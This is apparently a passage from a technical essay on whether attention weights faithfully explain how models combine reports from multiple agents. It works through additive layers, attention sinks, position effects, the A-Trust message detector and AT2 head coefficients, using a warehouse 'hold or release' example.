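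The pair terms also make the single terms harder to interpret. A function f_12 may include a part that depends only on Q_1, and training can move that part between f_12 and f_1 with little effect on the total. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine how much credit belongs to agent 1 and how much to the pair. The state term f₀(s) bypasses all the agents, so the team estimate may be good even if they contribute little to it.

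NA2Q matched or beat most of its rivals, including Qatten, on two sets of games. The retest of Qatten described earlier is a reason to be cautious about such comparisons. Results on hard StarCraft maps improved when Liu, Zhu and Chen allowed terms for pairs of agents and then for groups of three. They settled on pairs because larger groups are hard to plot, so they gave up some performance for readability.

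Madsen and colleagues use an additive layer in their language model, with terms for named concepts instead of agents. The terms add up exactly to the score for each possible next word. The layer accounts for 4% of the model's 8 billion parameters. By the company's figures, the model scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from making the model readable. The sum also includes a remainder that belongs to no named concept. The company therefore measures how much of each prediction comes from the concepts, and any additive layer with a term like f₀ needs the same check.

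### Training weights to be more informative

Instead of adding up separate terms, a designer can keep softmax attention and change the training. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, address the mixing of inputs in recurrent text models. Classification gives the encoder no reason to keep each word's vector close to the word itself. They therefore add a penalty to the loss:

(δ/T) Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖²

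Here e_t is the vector of word t before encoding, h_t is its vector afterwards, T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version, the model must also guess masked words. Tutek and Šnajder conclude that such training makes attention a more credible explanation of recurrent models.

However, their definition of faithful weights requires most of the weight to fall on words that a human reader considers relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg would call that plausibility. A small distance between h_t and e_t limits mixing, but it doesn't show that the decision depends on the word. Applied to agents, the same penalty would discourage the exchange of information between reports, even when it improves decisions.

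*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) multiplies each weighted vector a_i h_i by a learned score r_i for its word, so the pooled output becomes Σ a_i r_i h_i. A word's score is the same in every text. The simplest version of the method did not lower F1 by more than 0.02 in any combination of dataset, encoder and attention formula. The table gives this version's average results with dot-product attention.

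| Ranking | Decisions changed by removing the top word | Share of words removed before the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, ordinary model | 5.4% | 0.60 |
| Weight, with word scores | 4.3% | 0.52 |
| Weight × gradient, ordinary model | 8.2% | 0.41 |
| Weight × gradient, with word scores | 11.8% | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement is in weight times gradient, and the plain weight gets worse at finding the single most important word. This makes sense because part of the multiplier is now in r_i, which the gradient includes and the weight does not. Decisions may also change after fewer removals because the new model is easier to influence than the old one. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that explanations that don't use attention also needed fewer removals in the new models, which suggests this difference between the models accounts for part of the improvement.

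For agents, r_i would be a fixed factor for each one. It would probably help less than it does for words, because "awful" suggests a bad review almost wherever it occurs, but the name "logger program" doesn't suggest a fault.

Supervising the weights requires examples in which the relevant reports are marked. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, this training helped on one collection of text but left the weights unfaithful on another. Planted agents can supply the marks without human labor, but only for artificial cases. Even when training makes the weights match the marks, it can shift influence into the values or a route around the layer, so removal tests are still necessary.

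Sparse weights shorten the explanation. With sparsemax, the chocolates' scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0 and 0. The output is 0.1, and removing the logger program or the clerk doesn't change it, as expected from their zero weights. But the warm hours in the lorry no longer affect the decision, and "hold" has a probability of only 52%.

A weight of exactly zero also doesn't mean that the agent's report was irrelevant. The logger program's score is right at the threshold, so a slightly higher score would have given it some weight, and a more alarming report might have raised the score. Sparsity doesn't undo mixing either. In the two-layer example, if the pooling layer gave the logger's position a weight of 1 and the clerk's position a weight of 0, the clerk's share by rollout would still be 0.4.

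## When the reports are text read by a language model

When a language model reads the reports as one text and writes the decision, its attention layers weight individual tokens rather than whole reports. Each head in each layer has its own attention weights.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Suppose it reads 300 tokens of reports on the chocolates and writes an answer of 50 tokens. For every token of the answer, each of the 1,024 heads gives a weight to each of the 300 report tokens, for a total of about 15 million weights. "Attention to the clerk" can only mean some average of these weights, and the result can depend on how the average is taken.

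### Systems that weigh agents in words

*Attention-MoA* uses the notation of an attention layer for a procedure carried out entirely in text. In each round, every agent answers the question and then writes a suggestion for improving each answer, including its own, so five agents write 25 suggestions. The paper labels the suggestion from agent i to agent j as α_ij, like an attention weight, though it is a piece of text. The agents then revise their answers, and another language model merges them.

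This procedure does not assign each agent a numerical weight. The version with smaller models merges the answers with the open model gpt-oss-20b, so an engineer could run it and average its attention over each revised answer. Even that average would be hard to interpret, because an agent's revised answer already includes suggestions from the other agents. The earlier networks whose encoders exchange information also mix the reports before combining them.

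Some systems of this type do compute a number for each report. *Learning What to Retain* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes one that stores agents' outputs in a shared memory, where a gate gives each output a probability of being shown to the next agent. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1. A value of 0.9 means that the next agent will very likely see the output, but it may not use it. Another model produces the final answer from everything in the memory, whatever the probabilities were.

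### Averaging over tokens and heads

Suppose one head of a language model has the following attention weights when the model writes its decision on the chocolates. The image model's report has 200 tokens with a weight of 0.001 each. The logger program's report has 20 tokens. The temperature token has a weight of 0.061, and the other 19 have 0.001 each. The clerk's report has 80 tokens with a weight of 0.0015 each. The remaining 0.6 of the attention goes to other parts of the prompt.

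| Agent | Tokens | Total weight | Mean per token | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (image model) | 200 | 0.200 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| B (logger program) | 20 | 0.080 | 0.0040 | 0.0012 |
| C (clerk) | 80 | 0.120 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

The total ranks the image model first, the mean ranks the logger program first, and the geometric mean ranks the clerk first. (The geometric mean of m weights is the mth root of their product.)

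The total favors long reports. The image model gets half of the attention on the reports, although none of its tokens stands out. If all 300 tokens had equal weights, it would get two thirds, because it wrote two thirds of the text. Having ten times as many tokens increases a report's total as much as adding ln 10, or 2.30, to every token's score, the same effect that copied reports had earlier.

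Taking the mean removes this advantage but favors shorter reports, because when two reports have the same total, the shorter one has the higher mean. A single large weight, such as the one on the temperature reading, barely changes the geometric mean. The total is a reasonable first guess at the effect of removing a whole report, since removing a long report takes away more text. The mean is better for comparing how closely the model attended to different passages.

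Averaging over heads can hide even more. Suppose 10 of the 1,024 heads copy facts from the reports into the answer, and each puts 0.9 of its weight on the temperature, while each of the other heads puts 0.01 there. The average is below 0.02, so the temperature looks unimportant even though the heads that copy facts into the answer put most of their weight on it.

### Sinks and position

Some attention goes to tokens that contain no information about the case. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when a head detects nothing relevant. In language models, it often goes to the first few tokens of the text, which researchers call *attention sinks*.

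*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* measured how the average weight changes with the distance between two tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, the weight at 95 tokens was 87% lower than at 5 tokens. At 100 tokens it jumped to about 3.7 times the weight at 5, because the sampling scheme happened to place the first token of the text at that distance.

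A sink can determine which agent seems to matter. In the example above, suppose 0.5 of the attention falls on the first token of the prompt. If the prompt opens with instructions, the image model's report gets 50% of the attention that falls on the reports. If the prompt opens with the image model's report, that share rises to 78%. Putting the clerk's report first would give the clerk 69%, and putting the logger program's first would give that program 64%. It is therefore better to open the prompt with instructions and leave the prompt's first tokens out of any average.

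Position also affects the weights of tokens after the first. In three models, the average weight at a distance of 50 tokens was 79% to 90% lower than at 5 tokens, so a report near the end of the prompt tends to get more attention whatever its content. In these models, a token's vector can also include information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. If the clerk's report comes last, its vectors can contain the image model's findings, but the image model's vectors can't contain anything from the clerk.

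The answers may also depend on where each report appears in the text. The same paper cites work in which language models retrieved facts from the middle of a long text less accurately than facts from the beginning or end. It also cites tests of 18 leading models whose performance declined well before the text reached its maximum length. If a model does neglect the middle report, low attention to that report may accurately reflect how the model made its decision, even though the decision was flawed.

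### How closely an average follows removal effects

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared averaged attention with the effects of removing parts of the input in three models that transcribe or translate speech. One part of each model encodes the audio, and another part writes the text, using attention to get information from the encoded audio. Papi and colleagues blanked out random parts of the audio 20,000 times to find which moments each written token depended on.

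The weights of individual heads predicted the removal effects poorly, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.52 in the smallest model. In that model, averaging the heads of the last layer gave a correlation of 0.59, higher than any single head's, while averages for the first two layers stayed below 0.2. Averages over all heads and layers correlated with the removal effects at about 0.49 to 0.63 across models and languages.

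The encoder's mixing of its inputs explains part of the gap. When Papi and colleagues blanked out the encoded vectors instead of the audio, the correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. The paper describes this as capturing 52% to 75% of the relevance, but the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so attention accounted for 27% to 57% of the variation in removal effects, even at the attention layer's input.

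The result also depends on how the removal effects are combined across sound frequencies and moments. In a preliminary test, taking the maximum gave a correlation of 0.57 with attention, and taking the mean gave 0.46. Attention is much faster to obtain, though. Processing the test set with the smallest model took about 2.5 minutes, while measuring the removal effects took about 27 hours. A correlation of 0.6 may be good enough for quickly choosing which moments to examine.

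### Raising attention and watching the output

A correlation can't show whether the output would change if the attention did. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested this by changing the attention directly. The intervention adds a number δ to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before softmax:

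a_j = softmax(q · k_j / √d + δ_j)

Here δ_j is δ for these tokens and 0 for all others. The paper had proposed that these tokens help a model carry information across a sentence. Setting δ to 2 in every layer and head raised average attention to them by 16% in one model and 24% in another.

If the extra attention helped, distance should have reduced the accuracy of the models' predictions less. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model showed no significant improvement. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but this result comes from only two runs. OPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, improved by an average of 1.6 points at short distances and lost 0.3 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.

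This is good evidence that attention can rise without improving the output, but weaker evidence that the attention had no influence, since a change can help some predictions and harm others. The paper also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while most of the null results are for longer distances. All the models were small, and none had been further trained to act as an assistant.

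A second experiment placed a fact among three similar ones and tested whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. As the distance to the fact grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84% and the smaller LLaMA model's from 35.5% to 58.5%, even though average attention falls over this range. The spacing between the facts also changed, so distance may not be the cause.

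In the paper's own figures, OPT's attention declines less with distance than LLaMA's, and OPT retrieved more facts. This suggests that the comparison between the two models fits what attention would predict, although the paper argues that it contradicts that prediction.

An engineer can apply the same intervention to a whole report, such as the logger program's, by adding δ to the scores of its tokens. If the probability of "hold" changes steadily as δ grows, the decision depends on how much attention that report gets. If the probability doesn't change, the report's share of attention explains the decision poorly.

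### Attention as a signal to decode

Attention can be useful even when a large weight doesn't mean a report should count. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) use it to detect untrustworthy messages between language-model agents. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages, each paired with a task and a description of the agent receiving it. Some messages are sound, and each of the others has one of six faults: a factual error, a contradiction, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording or poor writing. The messages with factual errors or bias came from existing collections, and GPT-4o wrote those with the other four faults.

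Llama 3.1 8B gave more attention to the untrustworthy messages than to the sound ones. He et al. illustrate this with seven messages that share one context, which alone don't show how general the pattern is. They suggest that the model may be dealing with uncertainty, resolving a conflict or detecting an error. Across the whole dataset, different heads were most active for different faults, for example head 2 for irrelevant messages and head 21 for unclear ones.

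Their method, A-Trust, computes the geometric mean of the weights on a message's tokens for each head in each layer. It then averages over the layers, leaving 32 numbers per message. For each fault, a logistic regression turns the 32 numbers into a probability that the message has that fault. Each regression was trained on 1,500 messages with the fault and 1,500 without it.

He and colleagues tested A-Trust in working multi-agent systems, using four sets of tasks and three arrangements of agents. They compared it with two other detectors, one based on *perplexity* (how unexpected a text is to a language model) and one that uses a language model to rate the message. The ranges cover all the tests.

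| Detector | Harmful messages flagged | Clean messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A-Trust | 77.1–90.4% | 6.7–9.6% |
| Perplexity | 43.1–65.3% | 2.3–6.3% |
| Asking a language model | 50.3–67.7% | 4.2–10.1% |

A-Trust did much better than asking a language model, at a similar rate of false alarms. The comparison with perplexity is less clear because the perplexity detector flagged fewer clean messages, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the harmful ones. When A-Trust's regression gave an uncertain result for a factual claim, a second language model looked the claim up with a search engine, so attention alone may not account for the whole detection rate.

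False alarms matter when harmful messages are rare. If one message in 20 is harmful, and the detector catches 85% of those but also flags 8% of the clean ones, only about 36% of the flagged messages are harmful. In the experiments, filtering messages with A-Trust raised the error rate on ordinary tasks by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the increase as "less than 2%".

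The false message might have the largest attention weight here, so a manager who took the weights as a statement of relevance would draw the wrong conclusion. A-Trust instead uses a regression on labeled examples to learn what the weights indicate, and the proper test is whether it classifies new messages correctly. Even perfect classification wouldn't show which message the final answer depended on.

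### Learning which heads to read

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train a similar combination of heads to predict removal effects. Their method, AT2, divides the input into *sources*, which can be tokens, sentences or whole reports. For source i, let A_{ℓh}(i) be the total weight that head h in layer ℓ puts on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The source's score is

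τ_i = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_{ℓh} A_{ℓh}(i)

Each head has one learned coefficient θ_{ℓh}, which stays the same for every case. Suppose a model had only two heads, with these totals for the warehouse reports:

| Agent | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Score with coefficients 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (image model) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B (logger program) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| C (clerk) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

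If removals show that head 1 is the better guide, the logger program ranks first instead of second. Coefficients can also be negative, so a score can indicate that a report counted against the answer.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and hid random tokens 32 times per example, on average half of the tokens each time. Each time, they recorded the probability of the original answer and converted it to log-odds. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with these log-odds. Doubling all the coefficients would not change the correlation, so the scores can rank the reports in a case, but they are not percentages of influence.

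One measure of success, the *top-k drop*, is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the k highest-scoring sources are removed:

ln p(answer | all sources) − ln p(answer | without the top k)

If removing the top source lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the log-probability drop is 1.39. A better ranking gives a larger drop. The other measure, the *linear datamodeling score*, tests random combinations of sources. It adds up the scores of the sources that remain after each removal and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. A method can do well on the top-k drop by finding a few important sources, but a high linear datamodeling score also requires reasonable scores for the other sources.

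Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two models that answer from documents and a third that first writes out its reasoning. On both measures, AT2 did better than a plain average over heads or gradients. It also did about as well as fitting scores directly to many removals for each case, even with Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging worked quite poorly. Direct fitting needed at least 32 runs per case to get similar results, while AT2 took less than half the time of one run.

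In another test, the model answered questions from a set of passages, most of which were distractions. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than choosing passages by plain averaging or by 32 removals. Discarding sources is more likely to help in this test than in a warehouse, where nobody has deliberately added irrelevant agents.

The coefficients transferred well from a general dataset to specific tasks, but each model needs its own set. The large coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers in the other two models.

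Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 can't represent interactions between sources, such as two reports of the same fault that can substitute for each other. They also point out that attention contributes to all the answers a model might plausibly give. If "hold" has a probability of 0.5 and "release" 0.4, the model may attend to reports that matter for either answer.

The attention weights evidently contain more information about the effect of removing a report than their plain average shows. But the coefficients that extract this information are fitted to the results of removing reports, so a manager should see the fitted score and not the raw attention.

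### A procedure for text reports

Suppose a language model runs on the warehouse's own computers, reads reports from several agents, and ends its answer with "hold" or "release". The prompt should start with the instructions and mark where each report begins and ends.

The engineer should first reorder the reports. With five agents, five rotations of the list put every agent in every position once, and five rotations of the reversed list change which agents come before which. Here are invented results for one pallet and three agents:

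| Order | Attention to A | Attention to B | Attention to C | Probability of "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| B, C, A | 25% | 60% | 15% | 58% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 56% |
| Average | 30% | 45% | 25% | 57% |

The original order made the image model look most important, but averaged over the orders, the logger program gets the most attention. The probability hardly changes, so the order affected the weights much more than the decision. If the probability had ranged from 57% to 30%, the engineer would have found a fault in the system itself. Averaging the decisions over several orders would reduce this fault but require extra runs.

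The engineer can next correct for length by dividing each report's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. In the earlier example of token weights, this gives 0.75 for the image model, 3.0 for the logger program and 1.1 for the clerk. The engineer can then add a few uninformative sentences to one report. If its total attention rises but the answer stays the same, the increase came from length, not importance. Asking every agent to fill in a form of the same length avoids much of the problem.

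To fit head coefficients, the engineer reruns past cases with different subsets of the reports and records the log-odds of the original decision in each run. A case with five reports has 32 subsets, so 200 such cases require 6,400 runs. But those cases contain only 1,000 reports, fewer than the 1,024 coefficients to fit for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, so the fit could easily capture noise in the data.

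Averaging each head over the layers, as in A-Trust, would leave 32 coefficients. Another solution is to remove sentences or tokens instead of whole reports, which provides many more sources per case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that coefficients trained on tokens also worked for sentences, but whole reports are longer still, so the coefficients would need to be checked on them separately.

The fitted scores then have to predict the effects of removing reports in cases not used in the fitting. The engineer should hold out whole cases, because different subsets of the same reports are too similar for a fair test. Useful comparisons are the plain average, the number of tokens in each report and its position in the prompt. If length alone predicts the removal effects as well as the fitted scores do, the attention weights add nothing. The check should include both deleting text and replacing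 it, because *ICE* showed that the two can lead to different conclusions. The engineer needs to refit the scores for each new version of the language model.

With only five agents, removing each report directly takes five extra runs per case. A fit that took 6,400 runs would start to save computation after 1,280 cases. Fitting makes more sense when the system needs an explanation immediately, or when the reports are long and the engineer wants to find the sentences that mattered.

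### When the provider does not expose the weights

An engineer only needs to be able to change the prompt to remove or reorder reports. If the provider returns the probabilities of the output tokens, the engineer can test all 32 subsets of five reports and compute removal effects or Shapley values as before. With many more reports, the engineer can remove random sets and fit one score per report, which needs no attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with this method. They fitted the scores with a technique that sets most of them to zero, so the method can work with fewer removals than sources if only a few sources matter.

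If the provider returns only text, the engineer has to repeat each prompt, using settings that let the answers vary, and count the answers. When "hold" and "release" are about equally likely, comparing 50 repetitions with a report to 50 without it gives a standard error of 10 percentage points for the difference in the share of "hold" answers, so only changes of about 20 points or more can be distinguished from chance. With 200 repetitions each, that threshold falls to about 10 points. These tests are practical for a disputed decision but probably not for every pallet.

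The engineer can also have an open model read the same reports and use that model's attention. A-Trust can work this way because its detector doesn't have to be the model that the agents use. This is reasonable for judging messages, since the regression only has to recognize bad ones. It is much weaker as an explanation of the closed model's decision, because the two models may rely on different reports. The engineer can check this by testing whether the open model's scores predict how the closed model's decision changes when a report is removed.

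An engineer can also ask the closed model which report it relied on. The reply is more generated text, and it may sound plausible without reflecting what affected the model's answer. If the model names the logger program, the engineer can test the claim by removing that program's report and seeing whether the answer changes.
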